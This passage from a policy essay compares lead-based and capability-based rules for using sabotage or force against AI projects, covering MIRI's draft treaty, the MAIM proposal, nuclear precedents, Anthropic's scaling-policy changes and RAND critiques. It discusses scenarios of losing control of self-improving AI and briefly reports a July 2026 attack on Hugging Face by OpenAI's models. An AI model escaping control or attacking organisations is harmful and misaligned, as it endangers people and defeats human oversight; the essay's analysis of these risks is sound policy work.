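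A fixed limit on training computation would soon be out of date. If the computation needed to reach a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, in three years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce what takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ today. The draft therefore also restricts research that would make training more efficient, and lets a technical body lower the thresholds. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and that the scheme would be in trouble if someone found a way to build powerful AI without large numbers of specialised chips.

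Article XII of the draft allows a member to take "Protective Actions" if there is credible evidence that any state or other actor is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the limits. These actions range up to sabotage and military force against the facilities. Except in an emergency, the member must first try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must explain publicly what it is attacking, why, and what would make it stop, and it may not use the occasion to seize territory or change a regime. The other members promise not to retaliate.

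The trigger for these measures is easier to prove than intent. Under Article II, any unauthorised AI development that breaks the training limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever its owners say they are doing. The rule applies to members and non-members, whether they are ahead or behind. MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) kept these terms. Both documents propose that states adopt the terms in stages, and in the 2026 version the first stage includes a joint American and Chinese promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

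In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in the United States, which took up parts of the idea. According to their official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the ban would cover systems that could plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity, which resembles MIRI's definition of an AI that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction. But it would also cover any AI that can match human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. That is a much lower bar, and some people would argue that existing systems already clear it. According to Scripps News, Casar said the bill would also prohibit "AI building AI" and models that can help design nuclear or biological weapons, so it addresses both of the shared dangers.

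The bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements and use tools such as export controls to stop superintelligence elsewhere, but it does not threaten other countries. It has little chance in a Republican Congress, as the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) notes, and the day before its release President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme to control AI". *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that legislators in Britain have also proposed a ban. These proposals resemble MIRI's more in their threshold than in their enforcement.

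### China, 1963–64

The nearest precedents for enforcement come from nuclear weapons. States have several times considered or used force against nuclear programmes far weaker than their own, which a threshold based on relative lead would give them no reason to do.

In 1963 the United States had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads and China had none. President Kennedy still feared that even a small Chinese arsenal would embolden Beijing and intimidate its neighbours. In July he told Averell Harriman, his envoy at the test-ban talks in Moscow, to find out whether the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. American officials went on studying strikes and sabotage into the Johnson administration.

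In April 1964 a State Department planner, Robert Johnson, concluded that a Chinese bomb would not matter enough to justify high military risks or great political damage. He thought China's force would be small and vulnerable, and that Beijing would have strong reason to be careful with it. In September President Johnson and his senior advisers decided that they would rather let China test a weapon than launch an unprovoked attack, but they kept open the option of attacking if war with China broke out for other reasons. China exploded its first bomb on 16 October 1964.

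The United States began with something like a capability rule for China's nuclear program, but dropped it because the bomb seemed tolerable in the hands of a weaker country that could be deterred from using it. That judgment was broadly right, since China has never used a nuclear weapon in war. But deterrence requires an owner who responds to threats, so the reasoning applies poorly to an AI that has escaped control. Deterrence also did not prevent proliferation, and American officials later concluded that China had given Pakistan a bomb design.

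### Iraq, 1981

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad. Prime Minister Menachem Begin's government said the reactor was meant to produce atomic bombs for use against Israel. It said it attacked when it did because the reactor would soon start operating, and bombing it after that would spread radioactive material over Baghdad. Begin said Israel would not allow any enemy to develop weapons of mass destruction, and he expected future Israeli governments to follow the precedent. This became known as the Begin doctrine, and Israel acted on it again in 2007 when it bombed a reactor in Syria.

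The doctrine's threshold is absolute capability. Iraq was nowhere near overtaking Israel, which most analysts believe had held nuclear weapons since the late 1960s, and the Israeli government did not claim otherwise. But the doctrine applies only to "enemy" states, so it does not cover Israel's own arsenal or those of its friends.

The UN Security Council, with American support, unanimously condemned the raid as a clear violation of the UN Charter. The same resolution called on Israel to place its own nuclear facilities under international safeguards, which it did not do. The raid removed a visible reactor, but Iraq then moved at least some of its effort to secret uranium enrichment, and inspectors discovered how far it had got only after the 1991 Gulf War.

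### Iran, 2025–26

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear and military sites on 13 June 2025, and nine days later the United States bombed the main enrichment facilities. Both said they were keeping Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. They and others had never settled which step toward a weapon mattered.

One possible threshold was enrichment itself. Enriched uranium can fuel a power station or, at much higher concentrations, a bomb. The 2015 nuclear agreement, which Trump abandoned in 2018, allowed Iran to enrich uranium to 3.67%. In April 2025 Trump's envoy Steve Witkoff seemed ready to accept a similar limit, but in May he said the United States could not allow even 1% of an enrichment capability. Iran replied that the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave it the right to enrich for peaceful purposes.

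Another line was the ability to build a weapon quickly. Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu had argued for this line since at least 2012, when he drew it in red across a cartoon bomb at the United Nations. By 2025 Iran was enriching uranium to 60%, a level close to weapons grade and with little civilian use, and Netanyahu said it had enough material for nine bombs. He also claimed that it had begun turning the material into weapons.

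American intelligence agencies had judged in March 2025 that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its leader had not authorised one, though Trump dismissed this assessment. By that assessment, Iran had not crossed the line if the line was building a weapon or deciding to build one. If the line was enrichment, Iran had been in breach for almost two decades. The capability line lay between these, and whether Iran had crossed it depended on how many weeks from a bomb was too close.

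A capability rule for AI would raise the same dispute. Scher and colleagues' training limits correspond to a ban on enrichment, since they apply long before anyone has a dangerous system. Such early limits leave the most time to respond, but they also cover many projects with harmless aims, and some governments will regard the restricted training as their right. A threshold set at finished superintelligence would be easier to defend in principle but might leave no time to respond.

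Force has not settled the matter in Iran. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, had had no access to the bombed sites since June 2025. The agency doesn't know what has happened to 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, according to *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (La Nouvelle Tribune, 2026). If enriched further, that could be enough for up to ten weapons. But the agency's director, Rafael Grossi, said in October 2026 that it had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities, so the strikes may well have delayed the programme.

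The United States and Israel went to war with Iran for a second time on 28 February 2026. La Nouvelle Tribune reports that they hit the main nuclear sites again, while The Times of Israel's *US, European powers press Iran to end ‘stonewalling’ on nuclear site inspections* says there have been no major strikes on those sites since 2025. Iran's government says inspectors may return only after the war ends permanently and its other conditions are met. Russia and China have backed its position that the attacks made normal inspections impossible, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*. The Western powers reply that no technical obstacle remains and that Iran is stalling. Either way, outsiders know less about Iran's most dangerous material than they did before the bombing.

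### The enforcer's own project

In all three cases the state that considered or used force had nuclear weapons itself, or almost certainly did. The cases show that governments care about absolute capability even in a rival that is far behind. But they include no example of a government applying the threshold to itself, and a capability rule that exempts its enforcer mainly preserves the enforcer's lead.

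A state's exemption for its own program was at least coherent for nuclear weapons. A state's bombs threaten other people much more than its own citizens, so a government could sensibly want to keep them and deny them to everyone else. Loss of control is different because a state's own project endangers its own population too. Suppose two states each run a project with an independent 10% risk of loss of control. If one destroys the other's project and continues its own, the combined risk falls from 19% to 10%. It could get the same reduction by closing its own project, without the danger of war.

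The exemption looks even worse to someone who thinks AI is very dangerous. If each project had a 95% chance of ending in catastrophe, stopping one of two would lower the total risk by less than five percentage points. Someone who accepts Yudkowsky's estimate should therefore care very little about stopping a single rival compared with stopping everyone.

Two rival governments could each argue that its own project is the safer one and act only against the other's. If one government put its own project's risk at 3% and its rival's at 15%, destroying the rival's project would cut the total from about 18% to 3%, while closing its own would leave 15%. That would be a good reason for selective enforcement if the figures were right. But the rival's leaders could make the same calculation with the figures reversed, and each side has obvious motives for trusting its own engineers. The two states would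 then sabotage each other in the name of safety while both kept building.

A government could also say that stopping alone would achieve nothing. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. The world would then face a similar danger from a different laboratory, and the United States would have lost its lead.

Even a selective rule might help by limiting the number of AI projects. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises only five nuclear-armed states and forbids its other members to join them. Though the treaty is plainly unequal, many scholars credit it with helping to keep the number of nuclear powers to nine. But the states that agreed not to build nuclear weapons received benefits in return, including help with civilian nuclear power and a promise of eventual disarmament, and many had an ally's arsenal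 to protect them. A country that lost its AI project to sabotage would get nothing in return. Delaney expects that if China attacked American projects while racing ahead with its own, the United States would probably escalate, but that it would be more willing to give way if China accepted limits too.

### Verified limits and an international enforcer

Supporters of the capability rule can reply that the self-exemption problem disappears if the limits are mutual and each side can check the other. Scher and colleagues designed their agreement around this. Neither the United States nor China would be exempt, and inspectors from both would have to approve the larger training runs in either country. Both would receive everything the technical body learned and would keep using their own intelligence services. A state that accepted those terms could hardly be using the rule to stay ahead, and Scher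 and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the agreement's drawbacks.

Verified limits have worked for a time in the nuclear field. The IAEA repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the main limits of the 2015 agreement until the United States withdrew, and for about a year afterwards. That record suggests inspection can work even between hostile governments, but only for as long as the strongest party wants it to.

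The order in which states give things up can also wreck a deal. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority control atomic energy, with penalties that no great power could veto, but it would have kept its own bombs until the system was running. The Soviet Union wanted the weapons banned and destroyed first, and the talks failed. To Moscow, the plan looked like a capability rule that temporarily exempted the only country with the capability. The AI draft avoids part of this problem because it would stop both leaders' largest training runs at the same time. But each could keep its existing models, and the better ones might be American.

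The agreement's weak point is the great-power veto. The United States and China would start as the only members of the executive council, which would decide by consensus. Surprise inspections of a suspected site would need the council's approval, so either country could apparently block an inspection of its own facilities. If one of them cheated, enforcement would fall to the other. That country would have to rely on its own spies and on Article XII, which lets a member act before the council reviews the action.

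Article XII also depends on a promise that may be impossible to keep, because a government would have to accept a rival's destruction of some of its most valuable facilities as legitimate. Scher and colleagues spell out the conditions in advance to make this easier, and a treaty both sides had signed would give an attacker a much better legal position than Israel had in 1981. Against a country that never signed, the usual legal objection to preventive force would remain, although the draft appeals to the right of self-defence under the UN Charter.

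An enforcer that answered to more than two governments would look fairer, but those governments would have to agree on what it should enforce. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has asked member states to set up a framework with independent oversight of AI risks by 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. Goldberg, in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, an interview with Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, describes governments that agree AI carries risks but disagree sharply over which ones matter, particularly between rich and poor countries. A government more worried about autonomous weapons or economic exclusion than about loss of control may see little reason to support force against a data centre. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist, but they think it could appear quickly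 if leaders came to believe the danger was real. A state without an agreement would also be most tempted to act alone at that point.

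## One trigger for both dangers

*Superintelligence Strategy* bases MAIM on the fear of a dominant rival and the fear of an uncontrolled AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a rival's very powerful AI endangers other states' survival whether or not the rival keeps control of it. A state that accepts this has a reason to stop the project without knowing which outcome is more likely.

Immediately after this argument, the authors claim that superpowers "will not accept a large disadvantage" in AI. On its own, this suggests the lead rule, but they also expect states to act because a rival might fail to control what it builds. One of their diagrams traces what could follow an American crash programme to build superintelligence. If either the United States or China pulls ahead and controls its AI, it may crush the other. Whichever country is ahead, a failure of control leads to "omnicide",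 the death of everyone.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang don't want states to use sabotage against every AI danger. They list six threats to national security and assign two to MAIM: weapons that would overturn the balance of power, and loss of control over automated AI research. Against terrorists who use AI to make pathogens, they would rely on controls over AI chips and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). MAIM therefore covers fewer dangers than a full capability rule could. Many people would consider an AI that could help design a pandemic virus dangerous enough to justify action, but Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would guard its weights instead of attacking the laboratory that built it.

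### Why fully automated AI research

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang chose fully automated AI research as their threshold because they think it could produce both dangers at once. They imagine an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, with 10,000 copies working around the clock. That is nominally the labour of a million researchers, though the copies would have to share a limited supply of chips for their experiments. Hendrycks and his co-authors assume a much smaller gain, but even a tenfold speedup would fit a decade of AI development into a year.

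At that speed, a small lead could become a large one. Suppose two states are three months apart, and each speeds up tenfold when it automates its research. In the three months before the second state automates, the first makes as much progress as it used to make in thirty. When the second state starts, it is still three months behind on the calendar, but the gap in capability is ten times as large as before. (The example assumes that the speed-up comes all at once and that the second state steals nothing.)

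Speed also makes AI harder to control. People might not have time to check one generation of AI systems before it had designed the next. Existing safeguards are only partly reliable, and nobody can rehearse the later stages at full scale without risking a loss of control. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang conclude that if people began automated research at full speed with today's best safeguards, losing control would be "highly likely and the default". They give no calculation, but the trigger would serve both purposes even if the risk were much lower.

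They worry that governments would go ahead anyway. Officials who thought falling behind was intolerable might accept a risk of 10% or more of losing control. During the wartime bomb project, the physicist Arthur Compton set a far stricter limit, accepting at most a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere.

The line also leaves a threatened state an alternative to giving up AI, and a government is more likely to comply with a threat if it finds the alternative acceptable. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that tying sabotage to especially risky methods will push rivals towards safer ones, so a state could keep improving its systems with human researchers in charge.

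### The reply to critics

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney had doubted that any state could gain a decisive lead, since the United States and China were probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answered in September 2025 that a state that automated its research could quickly turn a small lead into a large one. They pointed out that most leading AI companies were planning to automate their research, and quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saying it might become possible to do a decade's research in a year or even a month. Companies have commercial reasons to make such predictions, so they are weak evidence that a state would pull ahead this way. But Hendrycks and Khoja's argument requires only that a government can't safely assume the companies are wrong.

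Hendrycks and Khoja also think that a state's allies would have good reason to be alarmed if it automated its AI research, because a loss of control would threaten them too. The lead rule gives allies no reason to act. Under the capability rule, a British government that trusted Washington completely could still object to an American project. Hendrycks and Khoja don't say whether it should help sabotage one.

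Critics said that MAIM had no clear red line, and its defenders replied that fully automated research was one. David Abecassis of MIRI had objected that this line is too close to superintelligence, since the step from one to the other might take only days or weeks. The defenders answered that most projections put that step at months or years, and that if the line did prove too late, inspections would help states commit to earlier ones.

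Their more basic answer is that deterrence doesn't need an exact line. Besides cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, they cite the law, which regulates behaviour with undefined words such as "reasonable". They consider tax law, which avoids such words, particularly fragile. Rival governments could start with a vague line and make it clearer by talking. If talks failed, the other side would learn from an early, mild act of sabotage that it had gone too far.

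The legal comparison is weaker because a court can decide afterwards what was reasonable, and no court could do that between Washington and Beijing. The cyberattack comparison is better, but its vagueness is simpler. Everyone knows that the forbidden act is wrecking vital systems, and only the amount of damage is uncertain. With MAIM, a rival may also be unsure what the threatening state objects to. If Beijing fears being left behind, Washington could reassure it by sharing its results. If Beijing fears a loss of control, sharing the results could create a second dangerous project. Washington couldn't tell from a mild act of sabotage which fear had prompted it.

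It is also unclear how much of the research AI systems must do before it counts as fully automated, and their share is already growing. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has had trouble defining a similar line for itself. In February 2026 its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, set a threshold at a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers couldn't tell whether this meant doubling researchers' productivity or doubling the rate of progress. Anthropic (2026) clarified in its log of updates to the policy that it meant the rate of progress. In July it added that a model would not cross the threshold if progress stayed steady or slowed, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. By then the company admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

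Anthropic's threshold depends on how fast AI is improving, while the MAIM threshold proposed by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang depends on whether people are still doing the research. A laboratory that handed all its research to AI systems but progressed no faster than before would cross the MAIM threshold but not Anthropic's. One that doubled its pace with human researchers still in charge would cross only Anthropic's. Two governments that both promised not to "automate AI research" could therefore sincerely disagree about whether one of them had broken the promise.

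### When two states automate together

Suppose the United States and China hand their AI research over to equally good systems in the same month. As with 85 and 82 in the earlier example, the danger of losing control is a reason to stop both projects, but the danger of domination is not a reason to stop either. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes sabotage as the response to an "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance", but each of these governments might only be trying to keep up. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang see the danger, and call it "global Russian roulette" when several powers gamble on automated research. They don't say whether the two states should sabotage each other's projects in this situation, or why either would take a threat of sabotage seriously from a government that was doing the same thing.

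They could reply that the balance wouldn't last, because small differences grow quickly once research is automated. Each state would then expect the other to pull ahead, and the fear of domination would return. This is plausible if progress depends on who starts first, but less so if the two states steal each other's results or face the same chip shortage. And a government that feared its rival would pull ahead might simply speed up its own project, which would make a loss of control more likely.

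The trigger also misses a state that gains a wide lead while people still do the research. In the earlier example, the state at 60 might have got there by having more chips and better engineers than its rival at 40. It might develop one of the weapons that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang worry about, such as a way to locate nuclear submarines. The state at 40 would be at the large disadvantage that they say superpowers won't accept, but its rival wouldn't have set off the trigger.

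The conclusion of *Superintelligence Strategy* leaves room for automated AI research if states do it slowly and together. It opposes letting the standoff last for decades and expresses the hope that economic growth and better relations will lead to a "slow, multilaterally supervised intelligence recursion", with little tolerance for risk and an agreement on sharing the benefits, which could eventually produce superintelligence. Sharing the benefits would answer the fear of domination, and slowness and supervision would answer the fear of losing control. Two equal states could therefore automate their research under joint supervision, but the same states racing side by side would be taking the gamble that the paper condemns.

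The hard part is deciding when the joint project is safe enough to begin. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want the accepted risk to be close to Compton's three in a million. A project with the 10% risk used in earlier examples would have to become more than 30,000 times safer, and nobody has a reliable way to measure so small a risk for AI. The authors expect human inspection to slow the process greatly, but they don't say who would judge that the risk was low enough. If the governments disagreed, they might go back to threats, since under MAIM a state can expect sabotage if "any rival believes" its project poses an unacceptable risk.

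### Requiring both conditions, or either

The single trigger works well when a dangerous capability and a decisive lead arrive together. For cases where they don't, a government could act only when both the lead rule and the capability rule are met, or whenever either is. The table applies each combination to the four pairs of scores from the earlier example, where the lead rule requires a gap of 15 points and the capability rule a level of 80.

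| Side ahead | Side behind | What the case looks like | Act only if both rules apply | Act if either rule applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 55 | Close rivals, neither dangerous | no action | no action |
| 60 | 40 | Wide lead, neither dangerous yet | no action | action |
| 85 | 82 | Close rivals, both dangerous | no action | action |
| 85 | 60 | Wide lead, one dangerous | action | action |

A government that acts only when a project has both a large lead and high absolute capability will rarely start a needless fight. But it will not act when two projects have capability levels of 85 and 82, even though the danger is large because each could lose control of its AI. It will also wait when the levels are 60 and 40, and so risks being unable to interfere by the time both conditions are met.

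Requiring both a lead and a set level of capability also removes the most demanding part of the capability rule, a state's duty to stop its own project. A state can't have a lead over itself, so only the state that is behind would have grounds to act, and only against its rival. The state at 85 could continue its project as long as it could withstand the sabotage.

A government that acts on either condition covers both dangers but responds to more false alarms. It would attack when the two states' capabilities were 60 and 40 even if the stronger state never meant to coerce anyone, and when they were 85 and 82 even if both states had good safeguards.

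Mistaken estimates also matter more under this rule. Suppose a state at 55 faces a rival at 60 but overestimates the rival by 10 points. It sees a gap of 15 and attacks, but it would do nothing if it required both conditions. Requiring both gives less protection against a larger mistake, because both conditions rely on the same estimate of the rival's capability. If the state overestimates the rival by 20 points, it sees a level of 80 and a gap of 25, so a single error satisfies both.

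Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang treat domination and loss of control as separate threats to survival, so the reasoning behind MAIM is closer to acting on either condition. Their main example, a race for a monopoly on superintelligence, meets both. Their escalation ladder suggests a compromise in which a government could demand inspections or threaten mild measures when one condition held, and use physical force only when both did. At 85 and 82, the two states would then inspect each other's projects but not bomb them. But if inspectors found that both projects were unsafe, neither state would have a strong way to stop the other.

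### Company policies that depend on a lead

No government has published a rule of this kind for AI. The nearest working example is Anthropic's policy for its own models. In earlier versions, Anthropic promised to reduce the absolute risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did, which was a capability rule. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that promise with commitments that depend on what competitors do.

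Anthropic now promises to delay development and deployment as needed if it has built, or is about to build, a model that could dramatically accelerate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic could make a strong argument that it had contained the catastrophic risk, or "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Even when it isn't ahead, Anthropic promises to delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. It makes no promise to delay when a careless competitor is close behind.

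Anthropic's policy requires both conditions, but a wide gap obliges the leading company to wait. Under the lead rule, the same gap gives the state behind a reason to attack. The policy restrains only the company itself and doesn't provide for action against a rival. Like a rule requiring both conditions before sabotage, the promise to wait is weakest when several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless.

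The lead also limits how long the company must wait. Suppose Anthropic were nine months ahead and considered any lead over three months significant. It would have to wait at most six months if its competitor kept advancing, even if making the model safe took two years.

Anthropic says it made the change because a company that pauses alone may let the least careful developers set the pace. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, reports another reason in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Under the old policy, crossing a threshold could force a costly pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed one. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an employee who pushed for the change concedes that Anthropic had let people believe it was "binding ourselves to the mast", although it had always kept the right to revise its commitments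 if competitors didn't make similar ones. A state that adopted a capability rule for its own project would face the same temptations.

Anthropic has since loosened the link between pausing and leading. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July 2026, keeps the lead condition unchanged, so the company promises to delay only when it has a significant lead or when all its competitors have contained the risk. But the policy also says that the company would "strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances. On 30 November 2026 the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). That is a weaker step than stopping development, because a company can still train models and use them internally.

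In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that developers must slow how fast they improve AI because work on preventing its risks was not keeping up. He thought even an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels could greatly reduce the danger, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. His plan would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access to AI companies. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Democratic governments would then seek coordination with China.

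Amodei (2026) went further on automated research in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November. He proposed legislation that would include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". This is close to the MAIM line, though he would have governments apply it to companies by law. He still considered a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Anthropic also plans a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

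Amodei admits that being ahead helps Anthropic pull other companies towards better safety practices but also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's attempt to lead encourages others to race towards superintelligence too. He also thinks even the best safety practices Anthropic hopes to spread are far from adequate.

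Amodei's proposals, like Anthropic's policy, are about restraint and don't include sabotage. The closest he comes to action against a rival is supporting restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment. He wants China to coordinate on safety, but he also wants to ensure that a slowdown doesn't let it overtake the United States and its allies. Chinese leaders might accept that arrangement if they worried mainly about loss of control. They would have less reason to accept it if they worried mainly about domination, because they would be agreeing to stay behind.

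## The case against acting on either threshold

Under the lead rule, the capability rule or any mixture of the two, a state should at some point be ready to attack a rival's AI project. Several researchers at RAND disagree. In March 2025, days after the MAIM proposal appeared, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argued in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that rivals would find threats of such an attack hard to believe and that making them would increase the danger of war.

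### Why the threat may fail

The United States and China each have hundreds of sites that matter to their AI industries. Rehman and colleagues think neither country could hit so many targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. A government that threatened such an attack would be threatening nuclear war to stop a research project, and its rival might well doubt the threat and continue.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can begin far below that level. Military cyber units spy on rivals and prepare to disrupt their technology even in quiet times, so they need little excuse to prepare attacks on data centres. This makes mild sabotage believable, but it doesn't show that it would be enough. A country with hundreds of sites can move work between them while it repairs the damage. The attacks that a government would order most readily are therefore likely to delay a project least,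 and it would be most afraid to order any that could end the project.

A state that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked could use it to prevent the attack, so a government that expected to win the race might ignore the threat of sabotage. Supporters of sabotage can set the threshold earlier to avoid this, but then they have to justify attacking a project that is further from being dangerous.

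Rehman and colleagues also see no obvious moment at which a government should act. They warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side would have to watch the other's laboratories obsessively for signs of the critical step and might misread what it saw.

Suppose the two governments together face 20 ambiguous events a year, such as a secretive new data centre or a sudden jump in a model's abilities, and each event has a 1% chance of provoking a mistaken attack. The chance of at least one such attack is 18% in a year and 63% in five years. If the chance per event is only 0.1%, the five-year risk is about 10%. Nobody knows the real figure, and a mistaken cyberattack need not lead to war. But the risk rises with the number of events that could count as a trigger, and the vague red lines that Hendrycks and Khoja defend increase that number.

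The two camps also disagree about who would be the aggressor. Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the description fits the bid for dominance, and that a state threatening sabotage is only defending the balance of power. In a crisis, each government might sincerely believe it was defending the balance and the other was seeking dominance.

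### Many small steps

Mazarr later explained more fully why no clear moment will arrive. He expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps" over a longer period than many forecasters suggest. Scientists will have to check an AI's discoveries and factories will have to make its inventions, so a better model may take years to give its owner a real advantage. Greater intelligence may bring smaller gains in biology and strategic decisions because both involve so much complexity and chance. He also thinks developers will need new training methods and new combinations of chips, which would make progress more uneven.

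If Mazarr is right, neither rule would give a clear point at which to act. A state falling behind could not identify the date on which the overall gap became decisive, and a government applying the capability rule would see a long series of slightly more dangerous systems. Fearon's model also partly supports him, because in that model two states can keep adjusting their bargain if power shifts slowly enough.

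The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* (2026) likewise denies that any single threshold confers a decisive advantage. It argues that the economic gains go to whoever spreads AI through industry fastest, and that China is probably ahead. Foreign Affairs' *How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power* (2026) argues that discoveries made with AI spread rapidly to America's rivals, so Washington has only a short time to turn each one into a lasting advantage and needs new institutions to do so.

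Mazarr's argument is weakest if the steps come quickly. If fully automated AI research packed a thousand steps into a few months, governments would experience them much as they would a single leap. His case therefore depends on a forecast that progress will be drawn out, and the case for MAIM on a forecast that it may be fast. He concedes that a single profound threshold could still appear, and that leaders who wrongly believed in one could act just as dangerously.

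For now, he sees little sign of that belief. American officials assume that the United States is ahead and can stay there, and most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual contest in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces Breakwater, a game for studying when competitors would resort to preventive action and how their expectations about AI affect that choice. The early plays have produced only initial observations and hypotheses.

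Mazarr expects AI to cause a series of separate, serious harms, from people using it to make a pathogen or attack infrastructure to systems causing damage on their own. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, which came after he wrote, fits this forecast. He thinks striking another great power's data centres would not remedy most of these dangers, because another great power would rarely be their source. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang partly agree, since they don't rely on sabotage to stop terrorists either. The dispute is therefore limited to domination by a rival and a loss of control severe enough to endanger other countries.

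### Mazarr's alternative

Mazarr calls his own strategy Resilient Equilibrium. It begins with a formal commitment by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI progress, the reverse of MAIM. Washington could adopt this as official doctrine, let others see some of its AI activities, and use new capabilities with restraint. The two governments could also work together against dangers they both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Mazarr admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to work, and he treats the promises as a base for further agreements.

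The second element is intelligence. The United States would try to learn as much as possible about AI programmes in China and elsewhere, detect misuse or loss of control early, and identify whoever was behind an attack. Mazarr expects this information to become more important than reports on a rival's armed forces. Under this approach, a government would use it mainly to avoid surprise and panic, so a mistake would do less harm than if the information could trigger an attack.

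The United States would also keep investing in AI so that nobody gained a significant lead over it. This removes a motive for desperate action, but if China did the same, the two countries' projects would stay close together as both became more capable. Supporters of the capability rule object to that situation, and Mazarr's answer depends on the last element of his proposal.

Resilience is the centre of the strategy. Countries would disperse and protect their AI facilities, improve cybersecurity, train people for emergencies, prepare to keep essential services running when systems fail, and work on keeping AI systems under control. Mazarr wants a state to be able to retaliate in many ways even after an attack, so that no rival could expect to strike without consequences. These measures would help with a cyberattack or a limited epidemic, but it is much less clear that any society could withstand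 a superintelligence that its operators could not stop.

### The AGI Rideout strategy

Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also rely on resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to cripple, develop the means to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons, and avoid disaster however fast the technology advances. They don't offer a way to win the race to AGI or to slow it down.

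The term "rideout" comes from nuclear strategy, where a force that could "ride out" an attack did not have to be launched at the first warning. In RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026), a podcast episode, Mueller compares the change he hopes for with the shift between the 1950s and the late 1960s. Early in the Cold War, American leaders feared that a surprise attack could destroy their ability to respond. Once both superpowers had weapons that would survive a first strike, crises became less intense, and a leader could wait for better information without risking everything. Frelinger, who began his career at RAND as a nuclear analyst, calls time an asset for this reason.

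They compare the competition to shooting the rapids rather than rowing in a regatta. The river carries the boat forward, the crew can't see far ahead, and staying upright matters more than finishing first. A government has only limited influence over how fast AI develops. It would be unwise to commit in advance to using force at a particular stage of development, because it doesn't know what that stage will look like.

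The comparison with nuclear weapons is strongest for surprise attack. Submarines and protected missiles worked because a few surviving warheads could do unbearable damage, so a state with fewer weapons could still deter its rival. Protecting an AI industry does not guarantee deterrence in the same way. If a rival's systems were improving much faster, a state could preserve all its data centres and still fall hopelessly behind, though its nuclear weapons or countermeasures might still protect it. The strategy therefore works best where the lead rule is least needed. It would still help a government that was unsure how much a lead was worth, because the government could wait and find out.

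### Three ways to prevent an attack

In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Mueller sorts the ways of preventing attacks on AI projects into denial, punishment and reassurance. MIRI, by contrast, used the terms denial and punishment for threats meant to stop an AI project.

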